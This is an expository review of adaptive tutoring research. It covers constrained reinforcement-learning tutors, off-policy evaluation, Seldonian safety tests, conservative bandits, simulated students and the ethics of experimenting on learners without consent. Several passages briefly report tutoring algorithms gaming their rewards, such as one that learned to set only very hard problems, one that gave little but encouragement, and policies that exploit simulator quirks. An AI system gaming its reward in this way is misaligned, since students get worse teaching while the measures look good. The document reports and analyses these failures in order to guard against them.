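Shen, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, tested a tutor that taught logic proofs to university students. For each new problem, the tutor either showed a worked example or had the student solve the problem, but the instructors limited how often it could choose each option. On every level, students had to see at least one worked example and solve at least one problem before solving the last problem themselves. Each level had three or four problems, so on a three-problem level the tutor could decide only whether the worked example came first or second.

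Shen and colleagues built this rule into the training. They added a running count of each action to the information the policy uses and attached a large penalty to any choice that would break the rule. The policy learned from records of 570 earlier students, for whom the tutor had chosen actions at random.

In the first experiment, 77 students got either the learned policy, which aimed to raise learning gains, or random choices within the same rule. Among students with low pretest scores, the 15 with the learned policy averaged 57 on the final test, and the 17 with random choices averaged 39. Students with high pretest scores averaged 54 with the learned policy and 59 with random choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

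A second experiment tested a policy rewarded for saving time. Students who started with low scores finished in 3.0 hours, compared with 3.9 under random choices, and did about as well on the final test. Students who started with high scores took 3.1 hours, compared with 2.3 under random choices, and averaged 56 on the test, compared with 64. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the two groups had only 34 and 26 such students. The trial would have needed more than 90 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss that large. The instructors' rule did nothing to prevent such a loss, because every sequence these students got followed the rule.

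The second experiment also included a policy that the researchers had trained without the rule. The tutor followed that policy only 51% of the time because fixed rules overrode it. Students learned no more than they did under random choices, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the overrides may explain this poor result. A developer who adds a limit after training should therefore test the policy again with the limit in place.

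### Four levels of difficulty in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger trial, in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All students had the same lectures, practice problems and chatbot to ask for help. Half, chosen at random, got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose whether the next problem should be easy, medium, hard or very hard.

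People controlled most of the rest. GPT-4o drafted the problems, a script checked the solutions, and teaching assistants edited the problems before students saw them. Each of the ten modules had a bank of 40 problems, and homework usually required 15. Both groups had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module.

The algorithm estimated how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. A language model counted these attempts from the student's submissions, ignoring those that changed only a typo or the spacing. If s is the current estimate, c the level at which the student will stop improving, and g the gap between the starting level and c, the share of the gap still to close is

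n = (s − c) / g

The target problem was easy while n was above 0.6, medium while it was above 0.4, hard while it was above 0.2, and very hard after that. For example, a student who started at five attempts, now needs 3.2 and will level off at two has n = 0.4, so the next problem should be hard. The reward was 1 for hitting the target and 0.25 less for each level away from it. People had therefore already decided how fast students should advance, and the algorithm had to work out where each student stood.

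The team set those three cut-offs by hand, using data from a summer 2024 pilot with 52 students. Technical faults kept the algorithm from updating reliably, so the pilot served mainly to collect data and guide a redesign of the platform.

Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, the main analysis covers 770. On a written exam without devices, students taught with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. The gain was 0.215 for beginners and 0.008 for students who already knew some Python, although, judging by the published p-values, this difference could be due to chance. Students with the algorithm completed about as many problems as the others but spent more time and made more attempts.

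The result depends partly on which students were included in the analysis. The team left out 94 students who had no exam result, 29 suspected of cheating, and 154 final-year students on a faster course. The algorithm had worked for only about half of that course, which is a sensible reason to exclude those students, but the team's registered plan did not provide for it. Including those final-year students lowers the gain to about 0.11, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual level.

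The trial cannot show how much limiting the algorithm's choices contributed to safety, because no group had a tutor without those limits. The limits did prevent the algorithm from writing a misleading problem or skipping a topic, so the worst it could do was give a student reviewed problems at the wrong level. That harm is hard to rule out for students who already knew some Python, because the published figures are consistent with a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations.

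A simulation by the same team suggests that the list of four levels would not have been enough by itself. When the researchers used the same reward to train a different algorithm on simulated students, it learned to set very hard problems every time, so they had to add a penalty for setting hard problems too early. That algorithm never taught a real student, but the minimums in the trial would have let it set very hard problems 11 times out of 15.

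The Taipei result is good evidence for letting software choose the difficulty of reviewed problems at a pace that people have set, but it doesn't reliably show what would happen if an agent wrote the problems or set the pace itself.

### Good teaching blocked, bad sequences allowed

A mistaken limit can also block the best teaching. Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated algebra students modelled on the records of 3,274 real ones. Software chose among 51 problems under one of 13 restrictions based on prerequisite graphs. With the strictest graph, the software learned quickly but settled on teaching that was much worse than the best.

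Their remedy is to run several copies of the software, each with a different graph, and to use the more successful copies more often. A copy drops out once it stops improving and another does better, provided that a copy with a looser graph remains. This method reached 90% of the best result with less than a twentieth of the simulated students that software without a graph needed.

The remedy suits a graph meant to save time, but applying it to a limit that protects students would be dangerous, because the software would abandon the limit whenever breaking it earned more reward. Mu and colleagues distinguish their restrictions from safety constraints. If a protective limit seems too strict, a person should decide whether to loosen it.

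A list of approved hints has the same drawback. For some CK-12 questions, none of the existing hints worked, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

Checking actions one at a time also misses harmful sequences. Reviewers in Taipei could read all 400 problems, but choosing one of four levels for each of 15 problems allows about a billion sequences (4 to the power of 15), and the minimums rule out less than a quarter of them. A prerequisite rule does not solve this, because it limits which topic comes next, not how the tutor teaches it. The tutor in Olukola and Rahimi's simulation could satisfy its prerequisite rule while giving little except encouragement. A cap on encouragement would have stopped that, but it might also have withheld encouragement from a student about to give up.

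### When a language model writes the sentences

Approving a hint settles what the student will read, but approving an instruction to a language model means the student will read new text that no person has checked. The 20 prompts in the Dutch trial by Chang and colleagues shared rules against giving away answers, but one simply told the model to be the best possible tutor and let it choose the teaching strategy.

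More detailed instructions do not guarantee control. Adak and colleagues cite research in which tutors drifted from the requested level over long conversations, and other work in which tutors adapted little to students' errors. The Taipei team randomly assigned one of three chatbot teaching styles to each student and found that the style had no significant effect on exam scores.

Some designers therefore use rules to choose the teaching move before the model writes anything. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early example in which the tutor has three moves and goes to the next one only when the student fails. For a step that requires adding two costs, the tutor first asks for the total, then tells the student to add 200 and 250, and finally gives the answer, 450. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) describes a system that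 goes further by fixing the content and structure of each reply in advance, so replacing the language model mainly changes the phrasing. The paper's tests covered the choice of content but not the finished text.

*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) compares this approach with a language model that makes its own teaching decisions. In Kadir's tutor, several small programs each propose a move, such as a hint or encouragement, and fixed priorities settle conflicts between them. If a student asks for a hint before trying the problem, a rule blocks the hint. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, wrote the replies in both tutors.

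| 2,400 simulated runs | Model decides | Rules decide |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching rules followed | 62.4% | 100% |
| Hints per conversation | 6.8 | 0.44 |
| Gain in estimated mastery | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The perfect score follows from the design, because the program blocks early hints. The language model is told not to change the program's decision, but an instruction is weaker than a block, so a reply meant as a small hint could still contain the solution. Kadir attributes the other tutor's larger mastery gain to excessive help that inflated the estimate. This is plausible because practice scores rose and exam scores fell in the Turkish trial, but results from simulated students cannot confirm it. Six human experts preferred the rule-based tutor in 132 of 144 comparisons, but their preferences are evidence of the dialogue's quality, not of learning.

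Fixed rules are hard to write for open-ended work, where students can take many routes to a solution. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (Cohn, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that helped 33 pairs of high-school students build computer simulations of moving objects. The tutor used a language model, GPT-5, to decide how to respond and, separately, to word the response. As the pairs got further with a task, it asked fewer questions to probe their understanding and suggested more next steps. The tutor records a reason for each decision, so a teacher can look for bad decisions afterwards, but no rule prevents them. The language model also writes these reasons, which may not be what produced the decisions.

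There is still little evidence that choosing the move first helps students learn. *AdaTutor* (2026), another tutor that selects a strategy before it replies, has results only from simulated students. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 62 had an explicit teaching policy, but only nine of those also estimated the student's knowledge, acted on that estimate and measured a later result.

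A developer can use text that a person has reviewed in advance for the moves that could do the most damage, such as telling a student that an answer is right or revealing a solution. Kadir's tutor already uses fixed templates when the language model is unavailable, and it could always use them for these moves, though its replies would sound more repetitive.

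## Tests a new teaching policy must pass before it is used

A tutor can keep every action within its limits and still teach worse than the lesson it replaces, so a developer also has to test the policy as a whole. The easiest evidence to get is the records of earlier students, but those students learned under a different policy.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. The standard method, importance weighting, weights each past choice by the new policy's probability of making that choice divided by the old policy's probability.

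Suppose a tutor gave hints A and B at even odds to 1,000 students, and a developer wants to know what would happen if it gave A 90% of the time. The developer would weight the results of students who got A by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and those of students who got B by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Hint | Students | Correct next answers | Weight | Weighted correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | 1.8 | 540 |
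| B | 500 | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Both | 1,000 | 550 | | 590 |

The estimated success rate is 59%, compared with 55% in the records, and the developer can calculate it without trying the new policy on anyone. The method requires no theory of how students learn, only the odds the old tutor used. The estimate loses some precision because it depends mostly on the students who got A. By a common rule of thumb, these 1,000 records are about as informative as 610 from students taught under the new policy.

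The loss is far greater when a lesson contains many choices, because the weights multiply. After ten choices between A and B, a student who got A every time has a weight of 1.8 to the power of 10, or 357. The new policy would give 35% of students this sequence, but the old tutor gave it to only about one in a thousand. There is a 38% chance that a set of 1,000 records includes no student who got it. By the same rule of thumb, the 1,000 records are now worth about seven, and with 20 choices they are worth less than one.

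Such an estimate can be right on average but misleading most of the time, because a few huge overestimates balance many underestimates. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, show this with an artificial task with ten positions in a row. Moving left earns 1 point and returns the player to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the last position, where each move right earns 10 points. A policy that nearly always moves right is clearly better than one that nearly always moves left.

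The researchers compared the two policies using 1,000 records of 200 random moves each. Importance weighting ranked the impatient policy higher about 60% of the time. A common variant, which steadies the estimate by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records, did so about 95% of the time. Both methods could similarly rank a tutoring policy that spends several lessons on groundwork below one that collects easy successes.

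Records of different lengths cause another error. In a second artificial task, each run lasts either two steps or 80. One policy does well in the short runs and has a true average reward of about 1.4, but the other does well in the long runs and averages about 39.5. The typical estimates were 0.98 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second, because the long runs had almost no weight. Doroudi and colleagues point out that this matters for educational software, where a bad policy may make students leave early and so produce short records.

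A developer can avoid multiplying weights by treating each exercise as a separate choice. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* with four sets of records, the largest from 100,000 students on Pix, a platform for digital skills. The software chose only the difficulty of the next exercise. The learned policies consistently scored higher than the existing ones, but these scores are estimates, not results from students who used the new policies.

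This approach ignores any effect of one exercise on the next. Girard and colleagues also calculated each student's ability from the student's whole record, including answers given after the choice under study. A live tutor would not have those answers, so it might choose less well than the estimates suggest.

### Choosing a policy for each new student

An estimate of how well a policy works for the average student may not hold for a new student. Gao and colleagues sorted students in a university probability course into four groups by their first actions in the tutoring software, then estimated the best policy for each group. For each of 12 problems, the software could show a worked example, have the student solve the problem, or work through it with the student.

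If the old tutor picked among the three options with equal probability, a new policy with one definite choice per problem would match all of the old tutor's choices for only about one student in 531,000. The earlier semesters had records for 1,148 students. Gao and colleagues added artificial records generated by a model trained on the real ones. Such records can make an estimate steadier, but they contain no new evidence about how students respond.

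In the final semester, the tutor randomly assigned each of 140 students one of four policies. To compare the methods for choosing a policy, the researchers looked at students whose assigned policy matched each method's choice. In the two weakest groups, students whose policy matched the new method's choice had average learning gains of 24.0 and 31.7 on the study's scale. Those whose policy matched the choice of standard off-policy methods had average losses of 11.7 and 19.9.

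One of those two groups had only 12 students, about three per policy, and the other had six, one or two per policy. That is too few to show that the method helps weak students. Random assignment was still a sound way to check the estimates, and with several hundred students in each group it could show whether the method helps them.

Gao, Yang and Chi acknowledge in *Get a Head Start* that off-policy estimates have led tutoring researchers to ineffective policies. In their university's system, independent experts also had to approve each candidate policy before students could receive it.

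### A floor with a stated chance of error

A developer with an estimate still has to decide whether it is good enough to release the policy. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose a rule for this decision. They call algorithms that follow it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series. The algorithm must satisfy

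Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm produces from it, and g measures harm, where any value above zero is unacceptable. The developer chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of releasing a harmful policy. To protect students from doing worse than they would under the baseline policy, the developer can define g as the baseline's expected result minus the new policy's.

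The probability applies to the whole procedure. If the developer repeated the procedure many times with new data, at most a share δ of the repetitions would release an unacceptable policy. The chance that a particular student comes to harm is different and could be much higher. UMass' *AI Safety*, a website by the same researchers, explains that they don't require certainty because an algorithm that had to be sure of never causing harm could never act.

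The procedure has four steps:

1. The algorithm splits the data into selection data and safety data.
2. It uses the selection data to find a policy that should perform well and pass the safety test.
3. It uses the safety data to calculate a cautious bound on that policy's harm.
4. If the bound is acceptable, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the tutor can keep its existing policy.

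The split matters because a developer who tries many policies will find some that look good by luck. If 100 policies all fall just short of the floor and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about five will pass, and a developer who picks the best performer on the same data will probably pick one of them. Testing one candidate after another on the safety data until something passes would cause the same problem.

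In a simplified case, each student gets a score from 0 to 1, and the policy's true average must be at least 0.65. Students in a pilot of the new policy average 0.73, and δ is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any spread of scores in this range, gives a lower bound on the true average:

lower bound = observed average − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of students in the safety data.

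| Students | Margin subtracted | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.19 | 0.54 | No solution found |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.64 | No solution found |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.67 | Policy passes |

The policy fails with 200 students even though their average is well above the floor, but it would pass with 235. It cannot pass for a group of 40 students tested separately, such as the language learners in a large school, if their average is the same. The school would have to keep that group on the baseline policy or use a less cautious test.

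Student's t-test gives a less conservative lower bound. If the scores in the group of 40 had a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound would be 0.68, and the policy would pass. But the t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian. The approximation is reasonable for 40 ordinary test scores but can be badly wrong when a few records have very large importance weights.

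The cautious test also needs many more students when it uses old records. With weights of up to 1.8, a weighted score can range from 0 to 1.8, and the developer needs about 760 students instead of 235. With ten choices and weights of up to 357, the number rises to about 30 million. A developer who wants a strict guarantee for a long lesson will therefore usually have to run a pilot.

Each test also has a chance of error. If a developer tests ten groups at δ = 0.05, the chance of wrongly passing the policy for at least one group could be as high as 50%. Setting δ to 0.005 for each group keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but each group then needs 414 students. An agent that tests a new policy on new data after each of 180 school days, at δ = 0.05, could still release up to nine harmful policies a year on average.

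Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, for whom a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though it lost reward whenever blood sugar fell too low. The Seldonian algorithm returned no such policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data.

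The diabetes result is encouraging for tutoring because treating diabetes also involves a sequence of decisions. But the simulator measured harm directly and soon after the dose, whereas a tutor may have to wait months for a test of what students remember.

### A tutorial that taught women a false rule

In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) applied the same approach to bandit problems in an algorithm called RobinHood. To test it on teaching, they invented a mathematical operation that rounds a tenth of the first number up to a whole number, then multiplies the result by the second number. For 16 and 4, the answer is 2 × 4 = 8. Paid online participants read a tutorial on the operation and then took a ten-question test.

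One tutorial explained the operation with computer code and examples, and another explained it in a deliberately convoluted way. A third gave men the correct definition and women a false one. People did take this third tutorial, apparently about 593 of them, since the experiment without it used records from 1,988 participants and the experiment with it used 2,581. If the share of women in this group was the same as overall, about 320 women learned a false rule.

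The harm was slight because nobody needs to know an invented operation. Still, people had to take the biased tutorial before the researchers had the records to test whether an algorithm would avoid it.

The researchers reweighted the records to represent a population that was 80% men. With so few women in the population, an algorithm that maximises the average could choose a tutorial that badly misleads women. RobinHood's safety test is meant to prevent this, and UMass reports that RobinHood can avoid unfair behaviour in the tutorial task.

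The harm that the test prevents depends on how the developer defines fairness. If the rule requires men and women to score about equally, a policy can pass by teaching men worse. Requiring each group to score at least as well as it does under the baseline policy would rule this out. Metevier and colleagues also allow a developer to compare each group's result with the best that any available policy could achieve for that group, which helps when the groups start from very different positions.

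In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), one reviewer suggested that the algorithm could choose versions at random instead of returning "no solution found", since random choice treats everyone alike. But random choice is a safe fallback only if every version is acceptable. With these three tutorials, it would give a third of women the false definition.

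RobinHood may also be difficult to use on a large platform. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that RobinHood searches for policies by trial and error, which is hard to scale to large datasets with many features.

### Keeping losses small while the software learns

A Seldonian test controls which policy goes into use, but it does not protect the students whose results supply the data. Conservative bandits limit losses during learning itself. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that at every step t, with high probability,

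expected total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per student and α is the share of it that the developer is willing to lose.

The algorithm tracks a budget, the amount by which the total exceeds this floor. Suppose the usual hint works 60% of the time and α is 0.1, so the floor is 0.54 correct answers per student. Each student who gets the usual hint adds 0.06 to the budget. A new hint might never work, so trying it once could reduce the budget by 0.54. After nine students get the usual hint, the budget reaches 0.54, so the tenth can get the new one.

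At first, only one student in ten gets the new hint. If it does well, the algorithm's cautious estimate of its success rate rises, and it can try the hint more often. Whenever another trial might push the budget below zero, the algorithm returns to the usual hint. Wu and colleagues proved that this loses less reward than building up the whole budget before trying anything new. Their experiments used only synthetic problems.

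The floor applies to the total number of correct answers, so a few students can bear the entire loss. Suppose the usual hint would produce 600 correct answers among 1,000 students, and the floor is 540. If 900 students get the usual hint and 100 get one that never works, the total is 540, which meets the floor even if those 100 are all language learners.

Later papers change what has to stay above the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the reward the algorithm actually receives, so bad luck also uses up the budget. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward of each choice to reach the floor.

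| Approach | What stays above the floor | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | The average result of a released policy | Losses among students who supplied the data, and among a minority of those who get the policy |
| Wu and colleagues | The expected total at every step | Severe losses for a few students, offset by results elsewhere |
| *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* | The actual total at every step | Severe losses for a few students, but with less room after bad luck |
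| *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* | The expected result of each choice | A loss of up to a share α at any choice |

A floor for each choice comes closest to protecting each student. In the example, it rules out any hint expected to work less than 54% of the time. But the algorithm has to establish that a hint meets the floor before using it, so it needs evidence from similar hints. The 2026 paper assumes that a choice's reward is a linear function of its features, which lets results for one choice inform predictions about another. The two CK-12 hints about membrane proteins suggest that relying on this assumption is risky, since both looked sensible but one worked far better.

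The software also needs the baseline's results, which a school may not have measured. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) includes a version of its algorithm that estimates them while it runs. A developer using it would still have to give some students the ordinary lesson to collect data for the estimate.

Courses in which one lesson builds on another are harder to protect. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that switching back to the baseline may not restore the budget immediately, because the baseline's results depend on what happened before. A student who missed a prerequisite during an experiment may still do badly in the ordinary lesson that follows. The paper also warns that a policy can meet a minimum for expected results and still perform poorly in practice.

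### What simulated students can rule out

A developer can first try a policy on simulated students, without risk to anyone. This works well for finding faults that depend little on how students learn. For example, simulations exposed the tutor that gave little except encouragement and the one that set only very hard problems. Testing a policy on simulated slow learners, fast learners and students who guess can also show whether its benefits depend on one kind of student.

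Good results in simulation are weaker evidence than results from real students. A policy trained on simulated students can learn to exploit quirks that real students don't have, and Girard and colleagues, citing Doroudi and others, warn that such policies may fail in practice. A simulator can also make a good policy look bad. A developer who trusted the simulator in the Dutch trial might have dropped the coaching prompt, even though results from real students favoured it.

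Language models can now play students in conversation, but that doesn't mean they learn as a student would. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* describes a language model that played Josh, a fifth-grader looking for a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. Fifteen trainee teachers each spoke with Josh five times in autumn 2025. They reported that Josh sometimes talked too much or was "too smart", which affected how they tried to draw out his thinking.

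A language model playing a student is a seriously flawed test of a tutor if it already knows the answer, because it can seem to learn from almost any explanation. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which draws on 2,000 real conversations between tutors and students, notes that language models also struggle to reproduce how people usually improve with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a valid simulator has to specify what the student knows and how that knowledge changes.

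Adak and colleagues list several such faults, including fake confusion, answers that leak into the student's replies, and a simulator and a judge that favour the same things. All of them make the tutor look better than it is, so a tutor that cannot teach even an overly cooperative simulated student probably needs more work. Success may only mean that the student was easy to teach.

Adak and colleagues note that a student simulator that can rank problems by difficulty may still be useless for evaluating a tutor that teaches by asking questions. When testing a policy, it matters most that simulated students respond to different teaching as real students do.

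A developer could check a simulator against experiments whose results are already known. Without having seen those results, a useful simulator should reproduce the gap between the two CK-12 hints and the gaps between many other pairs, including some that experts find hard to tell apart. Even then, the check would cover only immediate answers.

### Outcomes, students and actions outside the records

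None of these tests checks whether the developer's measure of success is the right one. The unrestricted chatbot in the Turkish trial would probably have passed a Seldonian test on practice scores, even though it harmed exam results. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not prevent harm the user never thought to specify.

The reward that Girard and colleagues used shows how easily an arbitrary feature can affect such a measure. A correct answer earns the difference in difficulty between the exercise and the easiest one available, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Under their model of student answers, the best exercise for a student of middling ability is one the student would get right about 73% of the time on Pix, but only 40% of the time in one of the ASSISTments datasets. These figures differ because the easiest exercise is easier on one platform than on the other.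 Adding a few very easy exercises would change the supposedly ideal difficulty for every student, even though nothing about their learning had changed.

Few developers have the results that better measures require. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutors that Adak and colleagues examined, only ten directly measured how much people learned, and only one measured delayed retention or transfer to new material.

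A test result can also become out of date when the students change. Suppose half the students are beginners, who average 0.58, and the other half average 0.88. The policy passes with an overall average of 0.73. If 80% of next year's students are beginners, the average falls to 0.64, below the floor of 0.65. A developer who knows the new mix can correct for this by reweighting the records, but reweighting can't correct for students who respond differently from before, for example because they now paste in answers from a chatbot. A live randomised comparison, like the one Schmucker and colleagues ran after analysing their records, would use current students and so reflect both changes.

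Importance weighting cannot evaluate a hint that the old tutor never gave, because the weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose a new policy gives hints A and B, which the old tutor used, to 80% of students and a newly written hint C to the rest. The basic estimate counts every student who gets C as having failed. The variant that divides by the total weight leaves these students out, so C could teach a false rule to a fifth of students without affecting the estimate.

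Nearly every reply from a language-model tutor is new in this sense, since its exact wording may never have been used before. A developer can still compare prompts or types of help the tutor has used many times, but the resulting estimate depends on new replies being about as good as earlier ones of the same type. Past data cannot confirm this for a hint an agent has just written. A person can read the hint first, and the developer can limit how many students see it, but its effect on learning will be unknown until some of them have tried it.

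## Whether learners must be asked

Medical researchers normally have to ask people's permission before trying something new on them, but schools change their textbooks and lessons without asking. A tutoring system that experiments on learners falls somewhere between the two.

### Pearson's encouraging messages

*Pearson Tests Growth-Mindset Messages in Software* (Herold, 2018) describes a test that the education publisher Pearson ran on more than 9,000 students using MyLab Programming, its practice software for introductory programming courses. Pearson randomly assigned 165 US colleges and universities to different versions of the software. One version had no added messages. Another had "growth-mindset" messages, which told students that programming skill comes from practice. A third told students how much effort a problem can take, for example by saying that some people had tried it 26 times.

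The test ran in spring 2017, and according to Gizmodo, neither the students nor their professors knew about it. Students who saw no messages attempted 212 problems, those who saw growth-mindset messages attempted 174, and those who saw the messages about effort attempted 156. But students who saw growth-mindset messages finished more of the problems they started, and were more likely to solve a problem they had at first got wrong.

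It is hard to say whether the messages harmed anyone. Students can attempt fewer problems without learning less, and the published results include no test of learning. Pearson also assigned whole colleges to groups, so an even split would put only about 55 colleges in each, and a few instructors who set long problem lists could shift a group's average. Kristen DiCerbo, then Pearson's vice president for learning research, said differences between instructors may have affected the results.

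Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Ben Williamson, who studies educational data at the University of Stirling, told Herold that students might not know such psychological experiments were taking place. Pearson replied that the change was a minor product update. It had considered whether the update needed ethical or legal review and had classed the messages as normal educational practice, for which federal guidelines do not require consent. It also said it had collected no information that identified individual students.

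David Porcaro, who was involved in the study, later gave another reason. He said Pearson had decided, after a long review, that telling students would affect the results (Tamez-Robledo, 2021, *Is It Ethical to Run Learning Experiments On Students Without Their Knowledge?*). That may justify hiding the messages' wording from students, but it is a weaker reason for not asking the colleges. Pearson could have asked 165 institutions for permission and asked them to keep the details confidential.

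### The exemption for normal educational practices

Pearson was referring to an exemption in the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people. The current text, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(1), exempts research on normal educational practices in established or commonly accepted educational settings. The practices must be unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required content or the assessment of their teachers. One of the rule's examples is research that compares teaching techniques. The rule does not require consent for exempt research, though researchers may still ask for it.

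A 2018 revision added the condition about students' opportunity to learn. The older exemption, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), applied when Pearson ran its test and did not include this condition.

In 2018 a committee advising HHS, the US health department, suggested that ethics boards read "normal" in the new text as routinely used in similar settings, or considered proven with the students concerned. To judge the risk to learning, it suggested checking whether the study departs from a curriculum tied to state or national standards, or takes up teaching time. It also pointed out that, unless federal student-privacy law applies, this is the only exemption with no privacy protection and no requirement for notice or voluntary participation.

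Those two checks would miss the harm in the Turkish trial of GPT Base. Students who used GPT Base covered the same topics in the same class time as the control group but did worse on the exam.

Universities also disagree about what the exemption covers. Fresno State (2025) defines normal practices as those that would happen even without the research, so randomly assigning students to different teaching strategies would probably not qualify. This reading is hard to reconcile with the rule's own example of comparing techniques. Although the definition is meant to be strict, an autonomous tutoring agent that experiments constantly as part of the product would meet it, because its experiments would happen even without the research.

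Many companies do not need the exemption. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so it usually does not cover a company that pays for tests of its own software. Work meant only to improve a service also may not count as research. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, note that hospital projects of this kind are often not subject to ethics review or the consent rules. The same hint test can therefore need review at a federally funded university but not at a company, even though the students' experience is identical.

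### Children, parents and terms of service

For research with children, the federal rules normally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough to understand, the child's assent. Assent means the child actively agrees; failing to object is not enough. But Ohio University's copy of the rules shows that exemptions can apply to research with children. A nine-year-old can therefore take part in an exempt comparison of hints without anyone asking the child or a parent.

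A school can ask learners even if it isn't required to, and a child can understand a short explanation, such as "The tutor sometimes tries different hints to find out which ones help. You can tell it to stop." Assent means little if the child can't stop the experiments, so the software needs a setting that turns them off.

Asking parents to opt in protects their choice better than letting them opt out, but it can make an experiment too small to be useful. Detecting a 10-point difference between two hints takes about 780 students. In a school of 1,000, an opt-out system would leave enough students if one family in ten declined. An opt-in system would leave too few if only half the forms came back, and the families who didn't return them might differ from those who did.

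An opt-out system treats silence as agreement, but many parents who say nothing may not agree. In a US poll reported by Education Week (2025), nearly seven in ten parents opposed giving AI software access to students' grades, assessment data or other personal information. The poll covered access to data, not experiments, but an adaptive tutor can hardly work without a record of students' answers.

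Accepting a platform's terms of use is an even weaker form of consent. Collin Lynch, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, told Tamez-Robledo that education differs from Facebook because people use Facebook by choice. A student whose homework is on a platform has to accept its terms to do the homework.

Agreeing to share data doesn't mean agreeing to be taught differently. UC San Diego (2018) used a consent form to ask students to let researchers analyse their grades, homework and exams to compare teaching techniques, in a study with about 500,000 expected participants. A student could agree to that and still object to a tutor that tries untested explanations on them.

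### The case for not asking

Reich (2018), in *Five Answers About EdTech Experiments*, defends experiments like Pearson's. Every publisher and teacher changes their materials over time, so some students get the old version and others the new one. If Pearson had given the messages to everyone in 2017, the students of 2016 would still not have received them. Randomly assigning students within one year creates no more inequality than changing the materials from one year to the next, and it shows whether the change worked. Reich worries that strict consent rules would make careful experiments harder to run than haphazard ones.

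The argument for skipping individual consent needs three premises:

1. Each version is something a teacher could use without asking.
2. Nobody knows which version is better.
3. Choosing between them at random adds no risk.

All three are plausible for two hints that teachers have written and reviewed. They become much less so when an agent runs the experiment.

An agent that invents its own hints may show students something no teacher has used or even read. Novelty alone is not a reason to require asking learners first, since teachers also improvise explanations without asking. But a teacher usually sees the student's reaction, and a mistake reaches one class, while an agent can repeat a false rule to thousands of students before anyone notices. The regulation's word "normal" doesn't settle whether learners must be asked, because giving hints is routine even when a particular hint is new.

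Even a hint that a teacher could use without asking learners may harm them, as CK-12's weaker hint about membrane proteins did. Lynch asked how anyone can know that a version is harmless before testing it.

The second premise describes equipoise, uncertainty among the relevant experts about which version is better. Equipoise fades as results come in, and Thompson sampling makes this measurable. Suppose 100 students have seen each of two hints, and 40 succeeded with hint A and 55 with hint B. The estimated probability that B is better is now about 98%, so the algorithm gives A to roughly one student in 60. On current estimates, that student is about 15 percentage points less likely to succeed than one who gets B.

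The loss is small, but a student who gets hint A is given help that is worse according to the system's own records, mainly to benefit later students. Equipoise cannot justify that choice. Outside experts may not know that equipoise no longer holds, because the evidence may exist only in the company's database.

The algorithm may also favour hint B by chance, or because B helps only with the next answer. The developer should therefore decide in advance which outcome matters and how much evidence is enough to end the experiment.

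The third premise can fail even when two hints are equally good on average. Suppose hint A works for 50% of 900 fluent students and 30% of 100 language learners, while hint B works for 48% of both groups. Either hint would produce 480 correct answers if everyone got it. Choosing at random would give the language learners an average success rate of 39%, or nine fewer correct answers than if a teacher who knew the class gave them all hint B. But if the school had been giving everyone hint A, choosing at random would help the language learners.

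### What people object to

Meyer and colleagues used Pearson's test as an example of a wider puzzle. Nobody seems to have complained when the software offered no encouragement, and few would have complained if it had encouraged everyone, but people objected when the company compared the two.

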